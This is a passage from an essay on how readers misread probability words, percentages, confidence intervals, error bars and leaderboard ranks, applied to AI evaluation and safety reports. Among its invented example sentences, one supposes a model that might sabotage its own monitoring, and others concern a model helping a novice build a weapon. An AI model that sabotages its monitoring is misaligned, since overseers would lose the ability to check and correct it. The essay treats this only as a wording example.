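Probability phrases also influence readers' decisions. In Teigen and Brun's (1999) *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, participants advised a patient who was considering a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that its benefit was "quite uncertain". Readers took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30–35%. In another group, which received the probability only as a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

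The researchers call this property directionality. Positive phrases, such as "possible" or "a chance", draw attention to the event happening, while negative phrases, such as "unlikely", "doubtful" or "not certain", draw attention to it not happening. Researchers test for directionality by asking people to complete a sentence with a reason. People complete "It is possible that she will win, because" with reasons why she might win, and "It is uncertain that she will win, because" with reasons why she might lose. Directionality is separate from whether the event is good or bad, so "unlikely" is a negative phrase even when the unlikely event is bad.

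Kent had noticed the same difficulty in a footnote. An analyst who thinks something important has a 30% chance of happening, and follows the table by calling it "improbable", will probably sound more dismissive than intended. Evaluators often face a similar choice of wording when they report dangerous capabilities. "There is a small chance that the model could help a novice make a weapon" and "It is unlikely that the model could help a novice make a weapon" might both stand for 10%, but the first encourages readers to ask for more safeguards and the second encourages them to approve the release. The contrast may be weaker here than in the migraine study, because "chance" draws attention to the possibility that the model could help, while "small" draws attention to the possibility that it couldn't. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reports that such mixed phrases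 are among the few whose direction is ambiguous.

The choice of phrase can also suggest a trend. Teigen describes research in which speakers called an event "probable" after its estimated probability had risen from 30% to 60%, and "not certain" after it had fallen from 90% to 60%. The phrase can therefore tell readers the direction of change, which "60%" alone would leave out, but a writer who chose it for variety suggests a trend unintentionally.

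When an outcome can vary in size, readers may take "possible" and "could" to refer to the largest one. Teigen (2025) told a class of students about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000, and asked them to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win". 80% wrote $1,000, the less likely prize. Readers may likewise take "the model could assist attackers" to refer to the worst attack, when the evaluator meant routine help with coding.

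### Why speakers prefer words and listeners prefer numbers

Several studies have found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers. Mandel and Irwin list some of the reasons speakers prefer words. Words take less effort, and many experts believe that their audience cannot handle numbers. Words are also harder to prove wrong, because nobody can easily check whether a "serious possibility" was the right call, while a record of 70% forecasts can be compared with what happened. Speakers also use words to be tactful, as when doctors tell a patient that a tumour is "possibly" malignant, which they sometimes do when they think it probably is.

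The more respectable reason for avoiding numbers is fear of false precision, since a number can look calculated even when it is someone's judgement. From 2004 to 2011, Alan Barnes, the director of a Canadian intelligence unit, had his analysts print figures such as "1/10" beside their probability phrases. The analysts resisted because of this fear, but Wintle and colleagues report that they got used to the practice and that the numbers drew more attention to the judgements themselves.

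Budescu and Wallsten's congruence principle holds that a statement should be as precise as the evidence behind it. When the evidence is weak, a range such as "between 5% and 30%" can meet that standard because it is both numerical and vague. Words fit the principle better when nobody can defend even a range. This may be true of the probability that a model will help cause an unprecedented kind of disaster, because there are no past cases to count. Teigen notes that listeners' preference for numbers also weakens when the probability is only loosely known. Kent's rule for "possible" was meant for these situations. Writers can use the word to tell readers to prepare for something without suggesting that anyone has worked out the odds.

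Kent thought, however, that estimates were rarely impossible to make, and that writers mostly used vague phrases to avoid making difficult ones. Readers can reasonably have a similar suspicion about a developer that used a probability to decide whether to release a model but published only a word such as "unlikely".

### "Cannot rule out", "very low" and "moderate confidence"

Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards, and some also publish risk reports, in which they argue that the remaining danger is acceptable. Three phrases from the 2025 and 2026 documents can leave readers unsure whether the author means a probability, a severity or the strength of the evidence. The example sentences below use these phrases but are invented.

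"We cannot rule out that the model would help a novice build a biological weapon" mainly describes the evidence. The word "weapon" conveys severity, but the only probability given is "more than zero". Teigen's review includes "it cannot be ruled out" among phrases that are too indeterminate to be useful. Taken literally, it is true after any finite test. For example, 300 attempts without a harmful answer cannot rule out a rate of 1%. The phrase becomes informative if the author says what result would have ruled out the danger and how far the tests fell short of it. It can still work as a warning in the way Kent hoped "possible" would, and several developers added safeguards in 2025 because of such a finding. Kent also warned that readers grow numb to "possible" if they see it too often, which could easily happen with a phrase that fits every model.

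In "The risk of catastrophic misuse is very low", "very low" could describe the probability, the expected harm or a mixture of the two, because "risk" covers both. Even when "low risk" clearly refers to probability, people disagree widely about how low it is. The British health official Kenneth Calman proposed calling medical risks "low" only when they were below 0.01%. Students and doctors in a study that Teigen cites took "low risk" to mean 5–10%, at least 500 times as much. This confusion might not matter for a side effect such as a headache, but a 5% chance of catastrophe would be alarming. A reader cannot tell from "very low" whether the author used a stricter threshold for that reason. Giving a number would help, but the label would still influence readers somewhat. In another study, people judged complications in 2 of every 1,000 patients to be worse when the text called the risk "high"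 than when it called it "low".

"We have moderate confidence that the model would not sabotage its monitoring" sounds like a probability of perhaps 60% or 70%, but the author may mean that the evidence is of middling quality. Van der Bles and colleagues call the first reading direct uncertainty and the second indirect. The IPCC keeps the two apart by using a separate scale for confidence. A sentence that combines both, such as "We have moderate confidence that the risk is very low", leaves readers to work out the overall probability themselves. Kent saw the same problem in "we believe it likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each meant 75%, a literal-minded reader could multiply them and get 56%, which the author almost certainly did not intend. The sentence about risk also omits how high the risk might be if the assessment is wrong, which is what a worried official would most want to know.

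The climate studies can predict only part of how people read such sentences. IPCC terms have defined ranges, so researchers could measure how far readers' interpretations differed from them. Most phrases in AI reports have no published range, so nobody can say whether a reader who takes "very low" to mean 3% has misread it. The finding that readers interpret terms as closer to 50% than their definitions therefore has no direct equivalent for AI reports. The finding that readers disagree with each other applies better, because Kent's colleagues, Wark's analysts and the volunteers with the spinners were also interpreting undefined phrases. Disagreement is likely to be wider over AI reports, because their readers range from engineers to journalists and have no shared scale.

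The best-supported remedy, printing a numerical range beside a phrase such as "very low", also requires the developer's staff to agree on the range. In trying to agree, they might discover, as Kent did, that the people who approved the phrase had different numbers in mind.

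## How readers understand percentages, ranges and confidence intervals

Replacing "unlikely" with "2%" tells readers which number the evaluator had in mind, but they still have to work out what it is a percentage of. If the evaluator adds a range, readers also have to guess what its two ends mean and which values between them are most likely.

### A percentage of what?

American weather forecasts have given the public a percentage chance of rain since 1965. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York whether a 30% chance meant rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Forecasters mean the last of these, that at least a trace of rain falls on 3 out of 10 days that follow weather like today's.

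About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose the forecasters' meaning, compared with between a fifth and a third of people in the European cities, where the most common answer was that it would rain 30% of the time. The Europeans also most often chose the forecasters' meaning as the least appropriate of the three. When asked to explain the forecast in their own words, several people in New York and Berlin said that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. Dutch forecasters had published percentages since 1975, yet most people in Amsterdam still chose another meaning.

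Most respondents could rephrase the probability correctly, for example as "3 in 10", but they did not know its reference class, the set of cases the percentage refers to. The share of people who misunderstand is less certain, because it depends on the answer options. In a 1980 survey of 79 people in Oregon, mostly students, which used longer and more careful options, only 3% thought the percentage referred to time and 3% to area. In a later American study of 450 students, led by the psychologist Susan Joslyn, about half knew the right meaning, according to Begley's *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy*. The misreading had little effect on one everyday decision. People who understood the forecast said they would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, on average, compared with 54% for those who chose "time" and 51% for those who chose "region".

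Evaluation scores are also often reported without stating what the percentage refers to. "84% accuracy" could mean that the model answers 84% of questions correctly, that each answer is 84% correct, or that 84% of users get what they need. Evaluators mean the first, for questions like those in the test. Readers need the same information about the "50%" in the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete.

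Misreading a safety result could have more serious consequences than misreading a rain forecast. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 different requests designed to provoke harmful answers, and 20 succeed. The resulting 2% harmful response rate could describe two very different models. One always gives harmful answers to only the same 20 requests, so an attacker who finds one of them succeeds every time. The other has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer to each of the 1,000 requests, so an attacker who sends one of them 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. In both cases, the rate doesn't measure how many ordinary users would receive a harmful answer, because the requests were designed to provoke such answers.

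Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend stating the reference class and ruling out the likely misreadings. An evaluator could write, "The model gave harmful answers to 20 of 1,000 requests designed to provoke them. This is not the share of users who will see a harmful answer." The researchers did not test this advice, and an explanation can itself mislead readers. For example, the Dutch weather institute's website paired a 30–70% chance of rain with the words "in some places", which gave readers the wrong meaning.

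### "20 in 1,000"

Many risk communicators recommend natural frequencies, which are counts of cases such as "20 in 1,000 requests". Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought this meant that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. When he instead said that three to five of every ten patients had such problems, his patients seemed less anxious.

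This is one doctor's experience, without a comparison group, and he switched from a percentage to a frequency at the same time as he named the reference class. He could have named the class and kept the percentage by saying "30–50% of my patients". Many people in the rain study explained the forecast as "a 3 in 10 chance", which looks like a frequency but doesn't specify what the 10 are. The main advantage of "20 in 1,000" may be that writers feel obliged to put a noun after it.

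Natural frequencies are more clearly useful when readers have to combine several percentages. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers are harmful, and that an automatic grader flags 90% of the harmful answers and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the grader flags 18 of the 20 harmful ones and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so only 18 of the 67 flagged answers, or 27%, are harmful. From the percentages alone, many readers would expect a flagged answer to be harmful.

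A single score such as 84% needs no such calculation, so switching to a frequency probably helps less. It can also mislead: if an evaluator saw one harmful answer in 50 attempts and reported it as "20 in 1,000", readers would imagine a test 20 times as large. Reporting the actual count avoids this and gives readers some idea of how much evidence there is. Percentages are still easier to compare when tests differ in size, as with 3 in 200 and 20 in 1,000, so it makes sense to print both the count and the percentage.

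### What the 95% refers to

The 95% in a confidence interval describes the method used to calculate it. If 100 evaluators each gave model A a fresh set of 400 similar questions and calculated an interval from their own results, about 95 of the intervals would contain A's true accuracy. A's published interval, from 80.4% to 87.6%, comes from one such test, and nobody can tell whether it contains A's true accuracy.

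In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) tested whether psychologists understood such intervals. They described a professor whose 95% confidence interval for a mean ran from 0.1 to 0.4, and asked participants to mark six statements about it as true or false. Hoekstra and colleagues considered all six false. The table shows how many participants marked each one true.

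| Statement, in shortened form | First-year students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The probability that the true mean is above 0 is at least 95% | 51% | 38% |
| The probability that the true mean is 0 is below 5% | 55% | 47% |
| The true mean is probably not 0 | 73% | 86% |
| There is a 95% probability that the true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 58% | 59% |
| We can be 95% confident that the true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 55% |
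| If we repeated the experiment, the true mean would be between 0.1 and 0.4 95% of the time | 66% | 58% |

Under the study's strict interpretation, the first four statements are false because they assign a probability to a fixed value or to a hypothesis about it, and the last two are false because they attach the 95% to two particular endpoints. The 118 researchers accepted an average of 3.45 of the six statements, and the 442 first-year students, who had never studied the subject, accepted 3.51. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six. Researchers who rated themselves as more experienced in statistics did no better.

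The students' answers may be weak evidence of how people misread intervals. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, point out that people who have never heard of a confidence interval can only guess when asked to tick "true" or "false". They repeated the survey in Madrid with two correct statements added. First-year students accepted correct and incorrect statements equally often, as they would if they were guessing. Master's students were more likely to accept the correct ones. When asked afterwards which questions they would rather have skipped, one in eight of the master's students said all of them.

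García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana also argue that some of the "false" statements have a correct reading. They compare an interval to a raffle ticket with a 95% chance of winning, in a raffle that is never drawn. In an ordinary raffle, a person holding one of 1,000 tickets can say before the draw that it has a 0.1% chance of winning, even though the winning number may already be fixed. In *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) rejected a similar defence by two other psychologists. The Madrid results do not settle the matter, because the master's students who still accepted many of the disputed statements after the researchers had removed the guesses may have either found the correct reading or been wrong.

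The most famous misreading of a 95% confidence interval is that there is a 95% probability that the true accuracy is in the published range. This does little harm if the reader has no other information about A, because a Bayesian interval, which does allow that statement, would be almost the same as the published one. Hoekstra and colleagues accept that the two kinds of interval can coincide but warn against treating them as interchangeable. The difference matters when readers have other information. For example, if every similar model had scored around 70%, a sensible reader would be less than 95% sure that A's true accuracy was in the published range.

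Two other mistakes could change what a buyer does. In an earlier study that Hoekstra and colleagues describe, about 30% of students took an interval that included zero to mean "no effect". Readers who made the same mistake with the interval for A's lead over B, −0.8 to 6.8 points, would wrongly conclude that the models are equally good. The other mistake is to expect the score from a second test to fall inside the first interval 95% of the time. The figure is about 83%, because chance affects both tests. A buyer who tests A on 400 new questions therefore has about a one in six chance of getting a score outside the published range, even if the developer did everything properly.

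These findings apply fairly directly to language model evaluations, which use the same kind of interval. But both surveys questioned psychology students and researchers, and many procurement officers know less statistics. The Madrid answers suggest that such readers may have no idea what an interval means, rather than a wrong idea. They would probably gain more from a sentence such as "we cannot tell from this test which model is better" than from a definition of confidence.

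### Which values in the range seem likely

If A's true accuracy is between 80.4% and 87.6%, values near 84% are more plausible than values near the ends, but many readers do not assume this. The three studies in *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found that people varied widely in which values they thought likely. Most thought either that the middle values were more likely or that all values were equally likely, and some thought the two ends were the most likely, as van der Bles and colleagues report. Adding a best estimate made more people favour the middle values, and simple graphics reduced the disagreement. The pattern was similar whether the uncertain quantity was a probability or an outcome, so the finding is more useful for accuracy and failure rates.

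Some readers seem to treat all values in a range as equally likely even when they are given a best estimate. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave 194 students the average yearly rainfall in invented towns and a range that had a 95%, 90%, 75% or 60% chance of containing next year's total. The students then estimated the chance that the total would fall within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. The number of students whose answers best fitted the view that all values were equally likely rose from 32 with the 60% range to 94 with the 95% range, although both ranges described the same rainfall pattern. Those 94 students put the chance of a total within 6 inches of the average about 20 percentage points too low. The counts are rough because each student gave only three answers to fit a curve to, but the trend is strong.

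The two studies disagree about who mistakenly treats all values in a range as equally likely. Dieckmann and colleagues found that people who were better with numbers more often judged the middle values to be more likely. Rinne and Mazzocco found that such people were more prone to the mistake, although their estimates were more accurate overall.

For A, the true accuracy has about a two in three chance of being in the middle half of the range, from 82.2% to 85.8%, but a reader who treats all values as equally likely would say one in two. The evaluator could print a 75% interval instead, from 81.9% to 86.1%. But such intervals miss the true value one time in four, and a reader who ignored the label would think the test was more precise than it was. Saying "most likely close to 84%" seems safer. Hoekstra and colleagues would not allow this wording for an ordinary confidence interval because,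 strictly, it gives probabilities to a fixed value. Their objection does not apply to a Bayesian interval.

Some readers focus on one end of a range. In an early study that van der Bles and colleagues describe, participants read that the risk of cancer from a chemical in drinking water was 1 in a million, but could be as low as zero or as high as 10 in a million. About half of them thought the highest number was the correct one. For the invented safety test with 20 harmful answers in 1,000 attempts, the 95% interval runs from 1.3% to 3.1%, and some readers would probably remember only the 3.1%.

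Ranges can lower people's opinion of something beneficial. In *Should We Communicate the Uncertainty of Educational Effects to Teachers?*, Lortie-Forgues, Sio and Inglis showed English teachers the estimated benefit of a teaching method. Some teachers also read that the figure could be, for example, "as high as 3 months, or as low as 1 month" of extra progress. These teachers found the description no harder to understand than the others did, but they judged the method less effective. Readers may lean towards the worse end of any range, in which case A's interval would make A look worse than a plain "84%" would. This is a guess, since the teachers may simply have marked the method down for being uncertain.

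Readers' prior opinions influence which end of a range they think is more likely. In *Seeing What You Want to See*, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) showed people ranges for future global warming. Those who accepted climate change were more likely to think the higher values more probable, while those who were less accepting of it tended to favour the lower values or treat all values as equally likely. Skill with numbers did not explain this effect, but the effect weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

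People already have strong opinions about the dangers of AI, so the climate study is a close parallel for a range such as "1.3% to 3.1% harmful answers". It is a weaker guide to commercial comparisons, because sales teams would emphasize one end of the range on purpose. A's team may well cite a lead of "up to 6.8 points", while B's points out that B could be ahead. In both cases, adding "most likely close to 2%" or "most likely close to 3 points" makes it harder to present one end of the range as the result.

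### A range mistaken for variation

Joslyn explains in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) that a forecast high of 53 degrees, which may sound definite, is the middle of a range of possible temperatures, say 49 to 56. Savelli and Joslyn found in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (2013) that some people who saw such a range in a graphic mistook it for the change in temperature between day and night, but almost nobody did when the range appeared only in text.

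Joslyn and Savelli's *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021) calls this the "deterministic construal error", in which people mistake an expression of uncertainty for a definite statement about something else. Europeans who read the rain forecast as "30% of the time" or "30% of the region" made a similar error, because both readings imply that it will certainly rain. Ranges are still worth including, since people who had them in the 2013 experiments were better at spotting unreliable forecasts. Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka's *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* (2017) also found that the benefits of ranges did not depend on education.

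A reader could similarly take "80.4% to 87.6%" to mean that A gets 80% on a bad day and 88% on a good one, or 80% in history and 88% in chemistry. None of these experiments tested evaluation scores, so we don't know how many readers would make this mistake. It would be harder to spot than in a weather forecast, because some published ranges for AI models do show variation. For example, if an evaluator runs a coding agent ten times and reports the lowest and highest scores, a reader would be right to see the range as the gap between its worst and best runs.

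A buyer may mistake 80.4%, the low end of the interval, for the worst A can do. The interval describes uncertainty about A's average over all similar questions, and A could do much worse on one customer's questions or in one subject. Evaluators can prevent some of this confusion by explaining where the range comes from: "We tested A on only 400 questions, so its average on all questions of this kind could be a few points higher or lower."

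### No harmful answers in 300 attempts

When a test finds 0 harmful answers in 300 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, the 95% upper bound. "0 in 300" shows no uncertainty, and many readers may take it to mean "never". Headline writers could also report it that way. This is a guess based on how easily people turn probabilities into definite statements. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that when he gave journalists percentages, they turned them into "it will rain" or "it will not rain".

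The closest experiment, also described by van der Bles and colleagues, tested how people use words for rare outcomes. Participants saw a chart of laptop battery life, ranging from 2.5 to 4.5 hours, and had to name a duration that was "improbable". They tended to choose 5 or 6 hours, which no battery had lasted, over durations that had occurred in 10% of cases. People can apparently think of an unobserved outcome as improbable rather than impossible, so they may interpret "0 in 300" the same way. But if a report calls harmful answers "unlikely" after finding 20 in 1,000, readers may assume that the test found none.

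Giving only the upper bound could cause the opposite mistake. The drinking-water study suggests that some readers of "the rate could be as high as 1%" would take 1% as the estimate and think the model had given about three harmful answers in the test. The evaluator can avoid both misreadings by giving the count and the bound together: "The model gave no harmful answers in 300 attempts. A test of this size could easily miss a problem that occurs once in 200 attempts, and it cannot rule out a rate of 1 in 100." At a rate of 1 in 100, 10,000 similar attempts would produce about 100 harmful answers.

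## How readers understand error bars and other graphs

A typical chart of model scores shows each score as the height of a bar. Developers who show uncertainty usually add a thin vertical line, called an error bar, through the top of each bar. Error bars have no standard meaning. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of 2012 articles in the journal *Nature Methods*. In those articles, 49% of error bars showed a standard error and 42% showed a standard deviation, which describes how widely individual measurements are spread. Only one showed a 95% confidence interval.

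AI developers mostly choose between standard errors and confidence intervals, which look very different for the invented models A and B:

| | Model A (84%) | Model B (81%) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard error either side | 82.2% to 85.8% | 79.0% to 83.0% | 0.8 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 80.4% to 87.6% | 77.2% to 84.8% | 4.4 points |

An error bar that extends one standard error either side of the measured accuracy contains the true accuracy in about 68% of repeated tests. A 95% interval is about twice as long.

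### Why overlap is a poor test

Many readers conclude that two models are equal if their error bars overlap and that one is better if they don't. This rule can give the wrong answer with either kind of bar.

Suppose two models took separate tests and each score has a standard error of s. Since the variances add, the standard error of the difference is √2 × s, or 1.41s. A lead is usually called statistically significant if its p-value, the probability that two equally good models would differ by at least that much, is below 5%. This requires a lead of 1.96 × 1.41s, or 2.77s. But two 95% intervals overlap until the lead reaches 3.92s, while two standard-error bars stop overlapping at 2s.

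For A and B, s is about 1.9 points. A lead of 3.8 to 5.3 points would therefore look clear on a chart with standard-error bars but would not be significant. A lead of 5.3 to 7.4 points would be significant even though the 95% intervals overlapped.

*Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) offers better rules. Two 95% intervals can overlap by about half the length of one arm (the part of the bar on one side of the score) before the p-value rises to 5%. Standard-error bars need a gap of about one standard error between them for the p-value to be about 5%. When the bars just touch, the p-value is about 0.6% for 95% intervals and 16% for standard-error bars. Cumming found that the rule for 95% intervals also works for proportions, such as the share of questions a model gets right, unless one of the overlapping arms is more than twice as long as the other.

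Even these rules fail for most comparisons of language models, because they apply only to separate samples. Cumming, Fidler and Vaux make the same point about repeated measurements of one group in *Error bars in experimental biology* (2007). A and B answered the same 400 questions, and their bars would look the same whether they disagreed on 60 questions or only 12, although A would be clearly ahead if they disagreed on only 12. An evaluator can avoid the problem by plotting A's lead as a single point with its own paired interval, from −0.8 to 6.8 points, and a line at zero. Hofman and colleagues suggest testing whether charts of differences improve readers' judgements, but did not test this themselves.

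Trained researchers also misjudge overlap. *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (Belia, Fidler and colleagues, 2005) describes an online study of 473 researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine journals. They were shown two averages with error bars and asked to position the averages so that the difference was just significant at the 5% level. According to R-bloggers' *How to tell when error bars correspond to a significant p-value* (2012), on average they placed 95% confidence intervals too far apart, at a p-value of 0.9%, and standard-error bars too close together, at 10.9%. Both placements are near the point where the bars just touch, so many of the researchers were probably using the same rule for both kinds of bar. Many also did not realise that it matters whether the averages come from the same group or separate ones.

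If buyers and journalists use the same rule, standard error bars will lead them to see differences that may be due to chance, and 95% intervals will lead them to miss some real ones. For someone choosing a product, missing a small lead is usually the less serious mistake. In a safety comparison it could be the more serious one, because the missed difference might be a rise in harmful answers.

Correll and Gleicher (2014), in *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, describe Associated Press advice that political reporters should say a candidate is leading only if the lead is more than twice the poll's margin of error. A reporter who applied this rule to A and B would not write that A had won, because that would require a lead of more than about 7.4 points.

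### Values inside the bar

Correll and Gleicher tested whether the solid bar itself misleads people. They compared bar charts against three designs that look the same above and below the average: a modified box plot, a gradient plot (a block of colour that fades out beyond the 95% interval) and a violin plot (a shape that is widest at the most likely values). The participants were North Americans recruited online, and the charts showed invented polls, snowfall forecasts or investment returns.

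In the first experiment, 96 people saw an average with its margin of error and a red dot 5, 10 or 15 units above or below the average. They rated how likely the dot was as an outcome. Dots the same distance above and below the average were equally likely, but people who saw bar charts rated the lower dots, which fell inside the bar, as more likely. People who saw the other three designs showed no significant bias.

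For model A, this bias would make a true accuracy of 82% seem more likely than 86%. On a chart of harmful answer rates, where lower is better, it would make readers too optimistic. Evaluators can plot each score as a dot with an interval through it instead of a solid bar.

Removing the error bars from the chart is a worse solution. In a second experiment, 48 people saw bar charts with a question such as "how likely is candidate A to receive 45% of the vote?" in place of the red dot. Half saw error bars, and half read the margin of error in text below the chart. Participants judged whether the result would be higher or lower than the stated figure. The group with text didn't show the bias, but they were much less accurate. Their judgments agreed with the poll's average in 62.2% of trials, compared with 91.6% for the group with error bars, yet they were more confident. Developers who put "±3.6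 points" in a footnote may cause similar errors.

Correll and Gleicher also criticize error bars for encouraging all-or-nothing reading, in which a value is either within the margin of error or not, but their evidence for this is weaker. In the third experiment, 96 people compared two candidates, cities or funds. With every design, their average confidence in the winner rose gradually as the statistical evidence got stronger, with no sudden change at the 5% level, though some individuals could still have changed their minds abruptly. People picked the likelier winner in 95.4% of trials and did equally well with all four designs. Bar charts did make them a little more confident, at 5.21 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.02 to 5.07 for the other designs. When the difference was not significant, the figures were 4.42 and 4.15. Correll and Gleicher acknowledge that the practical importance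 of such small differences is hard to determine.

### An interval for the average, or for one outcome

Even readers who understand that an interval shows uncertainty may misunderstand what is uncertain. Hofman and colleagues asked people to imagine sliding a boulder across ice against an equally skilled opponent, for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides varied so much that the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

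Some people saw 95% confidence intervals for the two averages, on an axis from 99 to 105 metres. These intervals were short because they were based on 1,000 slides of each boulder. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which cover 95% of individual slides, on an axis from 70 to 130 metres. After excluding people who failed an attention check, the researchers had 1,743 participants.

| | Confidence intervals | Prediction intervals | Correct answer |
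|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning with the special boulder | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Amount they would pay to rent it (Ice Dollars) | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

For someone who doesn't mind risk, the correct payment is the extra 7% chance of winning multiplied by the prize. When the caption described both kinds of interval, the gap in payments narrowed from 30 to 18 Ice Dollars.

A second experiment, with 1,830 people, tested whether the cropped axis caused the misunderstanding. Some participants saw the confidence intervals on the longer axis, which made the two averages look much closer together. They offered 70 Ice Dollars, compared with 88 for those who saw them on the cropped axis and 52 for those who saw prediction intervals. Their estimates of the chance of winning improved only slightly. A longer axis therefore helps, but most of the misunderstanding came from what the intervals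 measured.

In a language model evaluation, a single question corresponds to a single slide. A did better than B on 36 of the 400 questions and worse on 24. If the test had 40,000 questions and gave the same scores, the error bars would be a tenth as long and A would look clearly better. But A would still do better than B on only 9% of questions and worse on 6%. Prediction intervals don't help here because each answer is either right or wrong, but an evaluator can print these percentages beside the chart.

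Which chart is misleading also depends on the reader's decision. Someone with one question should care about individual outcomes and has little reason to prefer A. A company that sends a model a million questions a year should care about the average, since a true lead of 3 points would mean 30,000 more right answers. Hofman and colleagues chose tasks in which individual outcomes mattered, so their results do not show that confidence intervals mislead people who need the average.

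### Counting dots and watching outcomes

Some designs let readers count possible outcomes instead of interpreting a line. A quantile dotplot divides a probability distribution into equally likely parts and draws one dot for each. In a plot with 50 dots, each dot stands for a 2% chance. A bus passenger who sees four dots before the 8-minute mark can work out that the bus has an 8% chance of arriving before then.

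In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) had participants use a simulated bus app to decide when to go to the stop. Participants earned more if they caught the bus without a long wait. With 50-dot quantile dotplots, their decisions were worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average, 5 percentage points more than with a single predicted time, and were more consistent.

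Curves showing the cumulative probability that the bus had arrived did nearly as well as dotplots, even though earlier researchers had thought such curves too hard for the public. Both did better than a sentence giving, for example, an 80% chance of arrival after a certain time. In an earlier study that Fernandes and colleagues describe, people's probability estimates were only slightly less variable with dotplots than with other graphs.

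An evaluator could draw A's lead over B as a dotplot with 50 dots. Given the 94% chance that A is better, 47 dots would fall on A's side of zero and 3 on B's. This might give buyers a better sense of the remaining doubt than an interval that includes zero. The bus experiment supports the idea only partly, because its participants improved with practice, making many decisions and seeing the result of each one, and buyers of AI seldom get such practice.

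Animation is another way to show individual outcomes. In a hypothetical outcome plot, each frame shows one random draw from the distribution, so viewers can count how often one quantity is higher than another. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, showed people the amounts of two chemicals in vials of sea water and asked how often a vial would contain more of chemical B than of chemical A. For one chart with error bars, the right answer was about 75%, but more than half of the 96 viewers answered about 50 percentage points too low. People who watched the animation made much more accurate judgements about two or three quantities. For most questions about a single quantity, error bars worked about as well.

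Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, also found an advantage for animation, this time over error bars and over static charts that draw many possible lines at once. But in the boulder experiment, Hofman and colleagues found no significant difference between animation and prediction intervals in either payments or estimated chances of winning. They suspect their questions made the task easier, because they first asked about the chance of winning with the standard boulder, which was obviously 50%. This may have kept people from answering in the wrong direction for the special boulder.

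Animation would suit an online leaderboard, where each frame could show one plausible set of scores and viewers could watch the top model change. But it can't be printed, and anyone who watches only a few frames gets only a rough idea of the probabilities.

### The hurricane cone

Readers may also mistake a shape that represents uncertainty for a physical object. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone on its forecast maps, starting at the storm's current position, to show where the storm's centre will probably go. The cone widens because forecasts are less certain further into the future. Many people think it shows the storm's size, and so expect the storm to grow. People just outside the cone may feel safe, although wind and flooding can reach far beyond the storm's centre.

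Some people misread a range of possible temperatures as the change from day to night. Readers may make a similar mistake with a forecast of AI progress, where the shaded band widens like the cone on a hurricane map. Some may think the widening shows future models becoming more erratic, or that the band shows the gap between each year's best and worst models. A label on the band, such as "we are less sure about later years", might prevent this, though nobody seems to have tested it on such forecasts.

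### Ranks and tiers on a leaderboard

Leaderboards add another problem because they turn scores into ranks, which look exact. Suppose ten equally good models take the same 400-question test, and the difference between any two scores has a paired standard error of 1.9 points, as it did for A and B. By chance alone, the top model would beat the bottom one by about 4 points on average, and the leaderboard would still rank them from 1 to 10.

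Large leaderboards also let readers make many comparisons. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 39 models, which makes 741 possible pairs. If all 39 were equally good on some test, about 37 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. As an informal remedy, Cumming suggests that readers who make many comparisons by eye look for a p-value below 1% instead of 5%.

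Some of this uncertainty disappears if the leaderboard groups models into tiers and does not rank them within a tier. But consistent tiers can be impossible to draw. Suppose that a third model, C, scores 78%, and that any lead of more than 3.8 points is significant. A's lead over B and B's lead over C are not significant, but A's lead over C is. B could share a tier with A or with C, but separating it from the other would suggest a significant difference where there is none.

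A range of ranks avoids this. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models clearly better than it, and its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number clearly worse.

| Model | Score | Usual rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 81% | 2 | 1–3 |
| C | 78% | 3 | 2–3 |

The experiments on error bars covered two or three quantities at a time and did not test ranks, so they cannot predict whether buyers would understand a rank of "1–3" or simply choose the model at the top of the table.

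### Unlabelled bars and awkward axes

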